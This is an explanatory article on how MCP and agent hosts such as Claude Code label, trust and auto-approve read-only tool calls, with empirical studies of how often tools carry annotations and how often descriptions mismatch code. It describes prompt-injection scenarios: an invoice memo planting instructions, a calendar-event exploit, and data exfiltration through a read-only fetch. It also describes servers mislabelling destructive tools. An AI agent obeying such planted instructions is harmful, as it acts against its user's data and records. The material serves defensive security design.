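# How AI agent products define, label and auto-approve read-only operations

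## What "read-only" means for an agent, and where it can be enforced

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that search files, query a database, send mail or change a record. Agent products commonly run calls that only return information immediately, and hold calls that change something until a person approves them. For example, Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, places file reads and text searches in a read-only tier that needs no approval.

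A read-only operation is meant to return information without changing the system that carries it out. A side effect is any change an operation makes besides returning its answer, such as a new file, an altered record or an outgoing message. Auto-approval means that a product runs a call without asking the user. It is only as reliable as the component that classifies calls as read-only, and that component differs between products.

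### The path of a tool call

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to "find last month's unpaid invoices" in the company's accounting system. The agent may reach that system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools supplied by separate programs. The application the bookkeeper uses, called the host, runs the model and forwards its calls to the server, the program that supplies the tools and carries out the calls. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host opens a separate connection, called a client, to each server, and a server can run on the user's machine or on the internet.

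Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the messages between client and server. For the bookkeeper's request, the whole sequence might run as follows:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. Here the list holds `search_invoices`, `update_invoice` and `send_reminder`.
2. The host gives the model this list along with the bookkeeper's request. The model selects `search_invoices` and fills in the arguments: status unpaid, and the first and last day of the previous month.
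3. The host decides whether to run the call or to ask the bookkeeper first.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments.
5. The server turns the call into a database query or a web request and attaches a credential, such as a password or token, that identifies it to the accounting system.
6. The accounting system checks the credential and returns the matching rows, which travel back through the server and the host to the model.

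The model only produces a tool name and arguments, and other programs execute the call, so a write can happen in several ways. The model may select `update_invoice` by mistake. The code behind `search_invoices` may alter a record as well as fetch it. Or the server may offer a general-purpose tool whose arguments determine whether a call reads or writes. An example in the MCP specification is `execute_sql`, which accepts any SQL database query as text.

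### Where a write can stop

The simplest precaution is an instruction to the model, such as "do not change any records", but it works only as far as the model follows it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Text in the prompt, or in the file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads, affects what the model attempts but not what the program allows.

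The server's developer can also label the tool. MCP provides optional metadata, called tool annotations, that describes how a tool behaves. One annotation, `readOnlyHint`, marks a tool as read-only. The host receives this label before any call, so it can use the label to decide whether to ask the user for approval. The label doesn't restrict what the tool's code can do. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server because, as a blog post from the Model Context Protocol project explains, a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files.

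The host is the first component on the path that can refuse a call outright. MCP's architecture makes it responsible for enforcing security policies and consent, and the specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. A host can act before or after the model chooses a tool. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, whereas a rule against one kind of shell command leaves the shell available and blocks matching commands when the model attempts them. A host can also apply different rules by location. Claude Code's file-reading and search tools run without asking the user inside the working directory but ask for permission outside it. However, the host cannot inspect what a tool such as `search_invoices` does once the call reaches someone else's server, so it has to decide based on the tool's name, description and label and the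 call's arguments.

Some servers have a read-only mode. Adding `/readonly` to the address of GitHub's MCP server limits the tool list to tools annotated as reads, according to a preview copy of the blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026). About 17% of users enable this mode. If the accounting server had one, `update_invoice` would not be on the list, so the model could not select it. A write tool wrongly annotated as a read would still be listed.

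The accounting system can also give the server a credential that permits only reading. Databases and cloud platforms usually group such permissions into named roles attached to accounts. In OAuth, a standard that lets users grant applications limited access to their accounts, a named set of permissions is called a scope. If the code behind `search_invoices` tries to alter a record, the accounting system rejects the attempt, regardless of how the tool is labeled. MCP allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, and it requires servers to implement their own access controls. Both provisions matter because a host with a narrow credential can call a server with a broad one, and the accounting system checks only the server's credential.

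Tools that run on the user's own computer can also use a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on what a process and its child processes may read, write or connect to. Suppose the bookkeeper has exported the invoices to a folder. A guide to Claude Code from the University of Vermont describes two ways to reach such files. The built-in file tools run inside the Claude Code process, while shell commands start separate programs such as `cat`, `python` or `git`. Different layers govern the two, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. A rule against the built-in editing tool may not stop a Python script from overwriting a spreadsheet in the folder, but a sandbox that denies writes to the folder does.

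These barriers differ most in who guarantees them. A guarantee is self-declared if the tool's own author makes the claim and nobody else checks it. It is externally enforced if the restriction is imposed by a component that neither the tool nor the model controls, such as a database, an identity service or an operating system. A host's check is harder to classify because the host is independent of the tool, but when it decides by the tool's label, it enforces the author's claim without testing it. The MCP project draws a similar distinction between hints, which inform decisions, and contracts, which enforce them. The project argues in its post that if the value of a proposed annotation depends on its being true, the guarantee belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

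### Three meanings of "read-only"

The same word covers three different claims.

- The author intends no change. `search_invoices` is read-only in this sense if the developer wrote it to search. A bug can break the claim, and so can a later version or a dishonest developer.
- The interface offers no write operation. A server that supplies only search tools is read-only in this sense. Its credential may still permit writing, so a flaw in the server, such as inserting an argument into a database query unchecked, could open a way to change records.
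- The system refuses writes. The accounting database rejects every update from this account, and the developer's intentions no longer matter to the records in it.

The strongest of these claims is that a system refuses writes, but it applies only to that system. A database that rejects updates does not stop the server from writing to its own disk or sending an email. Anyone relying on a read-only guarantee needs to know which system it covers.

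### Side effects and HTTP's safe methods

Almost no tool would qualify as read-only if "no side effects" were taken literally, because even a tool that only searches usually changes something. For example, `search_invoices` may add a line to an access log, cache its result to speed up the next search, and count towards a monthly usage limit.

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request web pages, faced this difficulty long before AI agents did. Each HTTP request names a method, such as GET to retrieve a page or POST to submit a form. The HTTP/1.0 standard, reproduced in *Safe Methods* from Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, recorded a convention that GET and its variant HEAD should only retrieve information. The convention was meant to let software alert users to requests that did more than that.

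*HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding et al., 2022), the current standard, calls a method safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client does not request or expect any change of state on the server. The definition concerns what the client asks for, and the standard explicitly allows servers to do more, because the client did not request the extra behaviour and cannot be held accountable for it. For example, most servers log every request, and a GET request remains safe even if the log fills the disk and the server fails. Clicking an advertisement is also a safe request, although it often charges the advertiser's account.

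The standard distinguishes safe methods so that search-engine crawlers and browsers that preload pages can work "without fear of causing harm". It also recommends that software make users aware of an unsafe action before requesting it. Agent products work in much the same way, running reads automatically and prompting the user before other operations.

HTTP relies on the website's owner to keep the promise. Fielding and colleagues give the example of content-editing software with addresses such as `page?do=delete`. The owner must disable that action for GET requests, because otherwise a crawler that follows every link will delete pages. The protocol cannot detect the mistake. A safe method in HTTP is thus a guarantee declared by the site's owner, with a clear rule about who is to blame if it is broken, but that rule does not restore the deleted pages. Similarly, the bookkeeper may find it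 useful to know that the server's developer was at fault, but the invoice has still changed.

The standard also shows what happens when a read-only request lacks a suitable label. A search with many filters fits poorly into the address of a GET request, so developers often send it by POST. Caches then skip the request, clients cannot safely retry it, and the systems in between have to treat it as if it changes something (InfoQ, 2026). *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) specified a new method for this case in June 2026. With QUERY, the client sends a body, as with POST, but asks the server to process it safely and idempotently, where idempotently means that repeating the request has the same intended effect as sending it once. The method suits a search for unpaid invoices, for example.

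### Why products treat reads differently

Agents read a lot. To find the unpaid invoices, an agent might look up how the system records payment status, run a search, notice that it used the wrong month and search again. With an approval prompt at each step, the agent would keep having to wait for the bookkeeper, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them without looking. The MCP project's post reports that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead.

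Reads also usually leave nothing to undo. If an agent searches the wrong month, it can search again. After a mistaken update, someone may have to find the old value and restore it, and nobody can recall a payment reminder once the customer has opened it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) makes a related division, sorting 177,436 public MCP tools by direct impact into perception, reasoning and action.

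A read can still disclose data, because whatever the agent reads enters the model's context, and the agent may then send it out through another tool. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists unauthorized release and unauthorized modification as separate violations, and a read-only restriction addresses only modification.

### Prompt injection

Reading also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. For example, a supplier could write in an invoice's memo field that the agent should mark all of that supplier's invoices as disputed. An ordinary search could return the memo, and the model might then call `update_invoice`, because language models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions embedded in such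 content.

The MCP project's post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event description, a calendar server and a tool that executes code on the user's machine. Fetching the event was a normal read, and the danger came from what the agent could do next. For the same reason, the post argues, the risk of a tool such as `search_emails` depends on which other tools are available in the session.

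Prompt injection weakens some safeguards more than others. The model may follow the planted text instead of an instruction not to change records. Annotations do not help the model resist, although a host can use them to decide when to ask the user. A read-only database account still works, because the database rejects the update regardless of which instruction the model followed.

### Fail-safe defaults

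Any scheme for sorting reads from writes will make errors, and its design largely determines whether they block reads or allow writes. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults", a principle they said E. Glaser suggested in 1965. Under this principle, a scheme denies access by default and lists the conditions that permit it. They argued that a mistake in such a scheme tends to refuse legitimate access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a scheme that lists what to forbid tends to allow access, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

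Suppose one host auto-approves a list of known reads and asks the bookkeeper about everything else. If its makers forget `search_invoices`, the bookkeeper gets an unnecessary prompt and complains. Another host asks about a list of known writes and runs everything else, so if its makers forget `void_invoice`, the agent can cancel invoices without anyone's approval. MCP's default is closer to the first host, since it treats a tool without annotations as a potentially destructive write, but the project acknowledges that clients vary in how strictly they follow this default. The default also protects only against missing labels, so a write tool falsely labelled read-only can still run without approval.

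Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply to the bookkeeper's case. Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object and treating any shortcut that remembers an earlier result with suspicion. MCP allows a server's tool list to change over time, so a host that approved a tool last week may be relying on a description that has since changed. Least privilege requires each program to run with only the permissions its job needs. For the invoice search, that means a credential that can read invoices but cannot open the payroll.

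### Four questions about a read-only guarantee

Two versions of the invoice search can look identical to the bookkeeper but offer very different protection. In the first, the server's developer has labelled the tool read-only, and the host auto-approves it because of that label. In the second, the server also connects to the database through an account that can only read. Four questions distinguish them, and the same questions apply to shell commands, mail permissions and cloud roles.

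| Question | Label only | Label and read-only database account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who declares the operation read-only? | The server's developer | The developer, and the administrator who sets up the account |
| Who checks the claim? | Nobody, unless someone reviews the server's code | The database, at each query |
| What does reading still permit? | Disclosure of anything the server's credential can reach | Disclosure of anything the account can read |
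| What happens when the claim is false? | The write succeeds and the bookkeeper sees no prompt | The database rejects changes to its records, but side effects elsewhere can still occur |

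## The Model Context Protocol's read-only hint

MCP's tool annotations are optional, so the bookkeeper's host receives them only if the server's developer added them. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, traces them to a change that Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote for the protocol's 26 March 2025 revision. The annotations consist of a display name, `title`, and four true-or-false hints.

### The four hints and their defaults

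The protocol's schema, the formal definition of its messages, gives each hint a meaning and a default. The table paraphrases Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference page for the Python code that the project generates from the schema.

| Hint | If true | If false | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify its environment | false |
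| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | The tool only adds | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect on the environment | Repeating a call may have a further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open world of external entities, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, as a memory tool does | true |

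`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only when `readOnlyHint` is false, so a host has to check `readOnlyHint` first. If a developer marks a search tool read-only and leaves out `destructiveHint`, the default of true does not make the search destructive. `openWorldHint` applies to both reads and writes. The four hints therefore have sixteen possible combinations but only ten distinct meanings, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest.

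A tool with no annotations counts as a write that may destroy data, may be unsafe to repeat and may reach outside systems. Setting one hint leaves the other defaults in place, so a tool annotated only with `openWorldHint: false` still counts as a write that may destroy data.

The host has to apply these defaults itself. In the Python code, a missing hint arrives as an empty value, and the default appears only in the accompanying comment. According to the documentation for the project's C# library, clients should likewise assume `destructiveHint` is true when it is unspecified. Python treats an empty value as false in a simple test, so a host that warns only "if destructive" would give no warning about an unlabelled tool.

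Developers can avoid depending on the defaults by setting every hint. The project's example server, Everything, long had annotations on just one tool. In January 2026, *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) proposed explicit values for all 18 tools, and the project merged the change in May.

### Labels for a search, a note and a deletion

Suppose the accounting server offers a search, a tool that adds a note to an invoice and a tool that deletes a draft. An accurate developer would label them like this:

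| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `search_invoices` | true | no meaning | no meaning | false |
| `add_note` | false | false | false | false |
| `delete_draft` | false | true | true | false |

`add_note` changes the record but destroys nothing. It is not idempotent, because calling it twice leaves two identical notes. `delete_draft` is idempotent, because once the draft is gone, a second call changes nothing. PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations*, a tutorial for a Rust library, also labels its record-deletion example idempotent and says the call is safe to retry. The retry is safe only because the first call has already removed the record.

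The closed-world label on `search_invoices` involves more judgement. In *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol project's blog, Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) point out that "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine. They recommend treating whatever a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content. The invoice search queries only the firm's own system, so its developer can reasonably call the domain closed, but a supplier may have written the memo that the search returns.

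The destructive hint has a gap too, because neither it nor the other three hints record whether a user can undo an action. `send_reminder` deletes nothing, so a developer could fairly describe it as additive, but nobody can recall the reminder afterwards.

### Cases the definition leaves open

MCP's definition of a read-only tool depends on the word "environment", which the annotation text does not define. This matters for a search that logs each query. HTTP's rule still treats such a request as safe, because the client did not ask for the log entry. MCP's wording concerns what the tool does, whatever the client asked for, so a literal reading would not count a tool that writes a log as read-only.

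Some developers read the hint literally. *Tool Annotations*, a documentation page from a small agent project, reserves `readOnlyHint` for tools with zero side effects and excludes tools that write logs, change session state or start processes. The project uses annotations partly to judge which calls can safely run at the same time. A shared log could matter for that purpose, since two calls might write to it at once, but it matters much less to a host deciding whether to ask the user for approval.

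The literal reading would also exclude many ordinary queries to online services. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes an `execute_sql` tool for BigQuery, the company's data warehouse, that automatically attaches a label to the job created for each query, so even a query that only selects rows creates a labeled job. A more practical reading would apply the hint to the data the user works with and disregard the service's own logs and counters, but the schema does not specify which reading applies.

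A tool that marks a message as seen when it reads it is harder to justify labelling as read-only. Suppose a mail tool called `get_message` returns a message and clears its unread flag. The flag is part of the mailbox, and a colleague who shares the mailbox may skip the message because it looks dealt with. Under MCP's wording the tool is a write, though an idempotent one, and a host that follows the label will ask for the user's approval before the agent opens each message. The developer can avoid these prompts by splitting the tool into one that fetches the message without changing the flag and another, `mark_as_seen`, that is labelled as a write.

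A tool that accepts any SQL has to be labeled as a destructive write, even when an agent only uses it to list unpaid invoices, because annotations describe the whole tool rather than a single call. Google Cloud's examples for `execute_sql` include statements that delete rows, drop a table and drop an entire dataset. A host that follows the label will prompt the user before every query. Relabeling the tool read-only might stop the prompts, but the tool would still accept the same statements. The read-only label would be accurate for a separate query tool that connects through a database account without write access.

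### The dispute over untrusted labels

The main objection to the original proposal was that clients could not trust the hint, and clearer definitions would not have solved that. The Model Context Protocol post quotes Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, who thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including `title`.

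The defaults support Hosmer's argument. Each one is the most cautious value, so a developer who sets a hint either repeats the default or claims that the tool is safer than the host would otherwise assume. A dishonest server could therefore benefit from setting `readOnlyHint` to `true`, but not to `false`. A host that discards an untrusted server's annotations loses only convenience, provided it applies the defaults instead.

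Hosmer's caution about `title` is justified in approval prompts, although `title` is only a display name and poses little risk in a menu of tools. Under the schema, clients should display the annotation's title in preference to the tool's internal name. A malicious server could therefore give `delete_draft` the title "View draft", and a user who sees only that title in an approval prompt could approve a deletion. Hungerford and colleagues consider `title` useful even from an untrusted server, because they see a bad name on the screen as the worst outcome.

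As a compromise, the 2025 revision kept the annotations but called all of them hints and required clients to treat them as untrusted by default. Each client decides how much weight to give them, based on the information it has about the server.

The compromise appears in two places, with stronger wording in one than in the other. On the original revision's page about tools, Model Context Protocol (2025) uses a capitalised "MUST", which marks a requirement, in the rule about treating annotations as untrusted. The schema goes further by saying that clients should never make decisions about tool use based on annotations from untrusted servers, but its "should" is lower-case. The stronger wording therefore covers how a client regards a label, but not whether it may act on one.

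### What makes a server trusted

Neither passage defines a trusted server. A host's maker has to decide who grants trust (the user, an administrator or the maker itself) and on what evidence. It also has to decide whether a server stays trusted after its code is updated.

Trusting a read-only label requires trusting the developer to be careful as well as honest. The bookkeeper may trust the accounting firm not to lie, but an honest developer can still forget that a search tool updates a "last viewed" field.

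The Model Context Protocol's tools specification warns that a server's self-reported name may not be unique and advises clients not to use it to tell servers apart. A host that trusted servers by name could therefore accept read-only labels from an impostor. It would need a more reliable way to identify servers, such as a verified web address or a signed software package.

Hungerford and colleagues write that a company running its own servers behind a login can base policy on those servers' labels, but that the labels on an unknown server someone installs from the internet are informational at best. According to the Model Context Protocol post, however, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinction. The distinction therefore has little practical effect. A user who installs a server for its search tool also ends up trusting all of the server's labels,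 probably without knowing that they exist.

### Hints and contracts

By March 2026 several groups had proposed new annotations, and Hungerford and colleagues suggested tentative questions for judging them. One was what a client would do differently because of the annotation. The existing hints pass this test, since a client can skip confirmation for a read-only tool, warn before running a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check an open-world tool's output for untrusted content.

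A company that runs both the host and the server can add a private field without changing the protocol, because every tool can carry extra metadata under a namespaced key, such as one beginning with the company's domain name. The company can then gather evidence from real use before proposing a standard annotation. Hosts from other makers will ignore the key because they are not programmed to read it.

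The most relevant question for read-only labels is whether the proposal is for a hint or for a contract, whose value depends on it being true. Hints work best when they remain useful even if some servers get them wrong.

By this test, `readOnlyHint` is a hint for some purposes and closer to a contract for others. If a host uses it to sort a menu, a wrong label puts a tool in the wrong group. If a host uses it to skip the approval prompt, a wrong label lets a write run before anyone sees it. According to the post, a hint from an untrusted server does not justify any action, because skipping a prompt makes sense only if the host believes the label. Auto-approval fits the idea of a hint least well, yet the post identifies it, along with prompts for destructive tools, as the most common use of annotations.

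Skipping the prompt can also expose private data, even when the read-only label is accurate. The Model Context Protocol's tools specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental disclosure. If a search is auto-approved, a bookkeeper has no chance to notice beforehand that the search terms contain a customer's bank details.

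The post suggests that a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call, can treat an imperfect label as one signal among several. For the bookkeeper, the engine might approve a call only if the tool is labelled read-only, an administrator has reviewed the server and the credential permits only reads. A falsely labelled tool could then write only if another safeguard also failed.

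### Risk across a session

A host can misjudge the danger of using tools together even if each tool is labeled accurately. Hungerford and colleagues draw on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow instructions planted in the untrusted content to collect the private data and send it out.

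The bookkeeper's server has all three elements. Its `search_invoices` tool returns private financial records, the memos in those records may contain text from suppliers, and its `send_reminder` tool sends messages to people outside the firm. Removing `send_reminder` would make the session safer without changing the search tool's label. Users also routinely combine tools from several servers, so a server's developer doesn't know which other tools will be present.

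`openWorldHint` can indicate that a tool contacts outside entities, but no current hint identifies private data. `readOnlyHint` can even make a tool that leaks data seem safe. A tool that fetches any web address might modify nothing and be correctly labeled read-only, yet an agent could put an invoice total in the address and disclose it to whoever runs the site.

The post quotes a commenter on Willison's newsletter who suggests tracking the session's state. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the host marks the session as tainted and either blocks any action that could send data out or requires a person to approve it. The bookkeeper's first search could run without a prompt, but a later call to `send_reminder` would need approval because the search returned untrusted content. The model could still follow the planted instructions, but the host would stop it from sending data out without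 approval. The host needs information about which tools expose the agent to untrusted content, and much of the current proposal work is meant to provide it.

### Open proposals

Changes to MCP go through documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). The March post listed five that concerned annotations or related capabilities. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, established an interest group to consider such proposals together and counted six. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI lead the group, which can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. The charter's opening agenda named four proposals, all drafts:

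| Proposal | Subject | Status in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-1862 | Checks before a tool runs | Draft |
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity of data | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | Annotations for governance and user experience | Draft |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | Draft |

GitHub and OpenAI proposed SEP-1913 after finding gaps while running MCP in production. A November 2025 commit summary, preserved in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, outlines the design. A server would label the data a tool returns as sensitive, private, from an open-world source or suspected of malicious activity, and would record where the data came from. The labels would stay with the data through the session and could apply to individual items in a mixed result. In the invoice search, the server could label a supplier's memo separately from the totals the firm's own staff entered.

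These labels are a reason for more caution, whereas `readOnlyHint: true` is a reason for less. If a server wrongly marks an invoice as sensitive, the bookkeeper may see an unnecessary prompt. It is more dangerous for a server to omit the label from data that needs it. The server still supplies the information, so the proposal lets an honest server report more but doesn't make a dishonest one easier to detect.

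SEP-1862 addresses the SQL problem by letting a client get annotations for a particular call before it runs. `execute_sql` could then be marked read-only for a query that selects rows and destructive for one that drops a table. The server would have to analyse the statement correctly, and the host would have to trust the server's annotations.

SEP-1984 would add a broader set of annotations for governance and user experience. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft because he could not see how the annotations would change a client's behaviour. The Model Context Protocol post based its question about client behaviour on this objection. The post also listed three proposals at an earlier stage, for the hints `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

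The interest group has left open the larger design questions in its charter: whether annotations should be able to change between calls, whether tool responses should carry them, and whether a few well-defined hints would work better than a larger vocabulary. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 offered an experimental Python implementation of SEP-1913 that covers health, financial and personal data as well as credentials. The group's repository, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), dates from 17 March 2026, and its latest recorded update was on 10 June.

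### The revision of July 2026

The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 adopted none of these annotation proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints, their defaults or the rule about trusted servers. The protocol's later list of changes awaiting the next release contains nothing on annotations either.

The revision does affect how hosts use the hints, because it removed the mechanism for resuming a broken response stream. A client that loses its connection during a call now has to send a new request. If the accounting server had already run `add_note`, the new request would add the note again. A host can use `idempotentHint` to decide whether to repeat the call automatically or ask the bookkeeper first.

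The revision also requires servers to state how long a client may treat a tool list as fresh. The specification's example uses 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. If a developer changes a read tool into a write tool and corrects its label, a host that relies on the stored list may keep auto-approving calls until that time runs out. Servers that support change notifications should announce the change sooner, but only subscribed clients will receive the notification.

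Finally, the revision requires HTTP requests to include the method and name in standard headers. A company could use these headers to block a tool such as `delete_draft` at a network gateway, regardless of the tool's annotations. The gateway would still rely on the tool's name, so it could not detect a deletion made by a tool called `search_invoices`.

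## How many MCP tools carry the hint, and how far the labels match the code

A read-only label saves the bookkeeper from approval prompts only if the developer has set it, and skipping those prompts is safe only if the label is correct. Researchers have counted the labels on tens of thousands of tools. They have also compared tools' written descriptions with their code, but no published study appears to have checked `readOnlyHint` against the code.

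### How many tools have a label

The largest count comes from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026). On 27 July 2026, the researchers copied the official MCP registry, a public list of 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no internet address to query. The researchers requested tool lists from the other 9,234, and 4,838 of them returned at least one tool, 98,291 in total. Of those tools, 26.0% had none of the four hints. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so their figures describe what servers declare.

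That figure depends heavily on one publisher, Pipeworx, which runs 1,274 of the servers that responded and supplies 45.0% of the tools. Pipeworx sets all four hints on all of its tools. Without Pipeworx, the share of tools with no hints rises to 47.2%, and the share with all four falls from 61.7% to 30.3%.

For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 of the registry's 7,258 servers that run on the user's own machine and are distributed through npm, a package service for JavaScript. Afsar launched each server once, without credentials or repairs. Of the 400, 195 started properly, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and two were unavailable. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations.

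Labels were even less common in a smaller sample. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked them by stars (users' bookmarks) and screened them by hand until they had 100 servers. Only 325 of the servers' 1,856 tools used annotations.

| Sample | Tools | Share with no annotations |
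| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable remote servers (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same servers without Pipeworx | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random local servers (Afsar) | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Popular GitHub projects (Shi, Fu and colleagues) | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The figures differ partly because the researchers studied different servers. Trofimov and Novikov left out servers that run only locally, and Afsar left out remote ones. In Afsar's count of the registry on 22 August 2026, 49.7% of servers were remote only and 43.6% were local only, so neither study gives a rate for MCP as a whole.

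Developers of remote servers may also have more reason to add labels. The Claude and ChatGPT directories require them, and Claude's directory accepts a server on its own only if it is remote. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

The choice of servers also affects how common labels appear to be, though the effect is hard to predict. Afsar ran the same program on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, and 41.5% of the tools on those that started had no annotations. Afsar concludes that curated samples make labelling look more common than it is. But the GitHub sample also consists of popular projects, and it has the fewest labels of all. This may be partly because its data is older. Shi, Fu and colleagues collected their vulnerability reports in February 2026 and probably gathered their tool data around the same time, about half a year before Afsar.

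A few large servers can also skew the percentage of tools that are labelled. One server in Afsar's sample offered 300 tools, about 11% of the total. Counting servers instead of tools avoids this problem. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. An earlier, unreleased run of the study had found four servers that labelled only some of their tools.

A missing label therefore usually reflects the developer's habits rather than the particular tool. If the accounting server's developer never added annotations, the host receives none for either `search_invoices` or `delete_draft`. Under MCP's defaults, both count as potentially destructive writes.

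### Labels filled in from a template

A label does not prove that anyone considered the tool it describes. Each of the four hints can be true, false or missing, which gives 81 possible combinations. Trofimov and Novikov found 66 of them in use, but one combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools. Excluding Pipeworx's tools, it covered 7.3%. These percentages imply that about four-fifths of Pipeworx's tools have this combination.

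Those values may well be correct, because a publisher whose tools mostly look things up would label most of them the same way. But the 44,227 labelled tools represent far fewer separate decisions, and a mistake in the template could mislabel thousands of tools at once.

The use of `destructiveHint` also suggests automatic labelling. The hint has no meaning on a read-only tool, yet 52.8% of all tools combine it with `readOnlyHint: true`. Only 12.9% set it where it applies, and 3.1% declare a destructive operation. Removing Pipeworx barely changes the last two figures.

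In the same data, at least 52.8% of all tools claim to be read-only, or at least 26.0% without Pipeworx. A host that trusted every label could therefore run at least a quarter of the non-Pipeworx tools without asking the user. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that a destructive label protects users only if the host shows a prompt because of it.

StackOne, which supplies tools to AI agents, records whether each action reads, writes, deletes, searches or executes, and its software computes the hints from that record. Someone still has to classify each action, but developers no longer have to keep several separate fields consistent.

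Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, part of a Harvard project, uses layers of defaults instead. A tool takes a general value unless its type, category or own settings override it. This saves work when a category contains hundreds of similar tools. But if a category of search tools defaults to read-only and a developer adds one that also saves its results, the new tool inherits the wrong label until someone overrides it.

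The host receives only `true` or `false`, so it cannot distinguish between these methods. Variation in hints within a server is weak evidence that someone distinguished between its tools. Among servers that offer several tools and set at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination of hints, but the median server gives its most common combination to about 79% of its tools.

### Comparing descriptions with code

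To find out whether tools do what their developers claim, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, built a program called DCIChecker. It compares each tool's name, input schema and written description with its source code. The researchers write Φ for what a tool is for and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, and call a tool inconsistent when:

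Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim

A description fails the test if the tool's function differs from the one described, or if the code has a side effect, such as a write, that the description omits. A description that mentions a write the code never makes still passes the side-effect part of the test.

Suppose the accounting server describes `search_invoices` as "search invoices by status and date", but a helper function also updates a "last viewed" field. DCIChecker would examine it in four steps:

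1. It finds the place in the code where the developer registers the tool, and extracts the description.
2. It collects the tool's main function and any helper functions within three levels of calls. It also lists sensitive operations such as web requests. Here it would pick up the helper that updates the field.
3. It gives the description and code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice. One prompt asks whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent.
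4. If the two answers differ, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the reasons and decide.

The researchers ask the model opposite questions because the wording affects its answer. On a set of 400 real tools that they labelled by hand, the question about consistency alone identified 47% of the inconsistent tools. The question about inconsistency identified all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. With the third prompt added, the program identified 97% of the inconsistent tools, and 96% of the tools it flagged were inconsistent.

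Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 2,214 servers written in Python. It extracted 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had both a description and code to compare. It found the description inconsistent with the code in 1,907 of these, or 11.2%. About 8% of the servers (183) accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools.

Most of the inconsistencies concerned the tool's purpose. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description of functions that the code did not have. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the inconsistencies, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of all valid pairs.

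The 2.8% figure includes tools that use far more computing power than disclosed and tools that send data elsewhere, neither of which necessarily changes a record. It also includes tools that are clearly not read-only, such as one that openly saves a file but also changes the file's permissions. The figure is therefore not the share of "read-only" tools that secretly write.

In other ways the figure is too low. The researchers counted each tool under its main problem, so a tool with both a misleading function and a hidden write could be counted only under the misleading function. DCIChecker also misses some cases: of the 200 tools in the hand-labelled set that it had passed, five were inconsistent. If the same rate held for all of the roughly 15,100 pairs it passed, it would have missed about 380. After allowing for pairs it wrongly flagged, the total would be about 2,200 inconsistent pairs,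 or 13% of the valid ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors.

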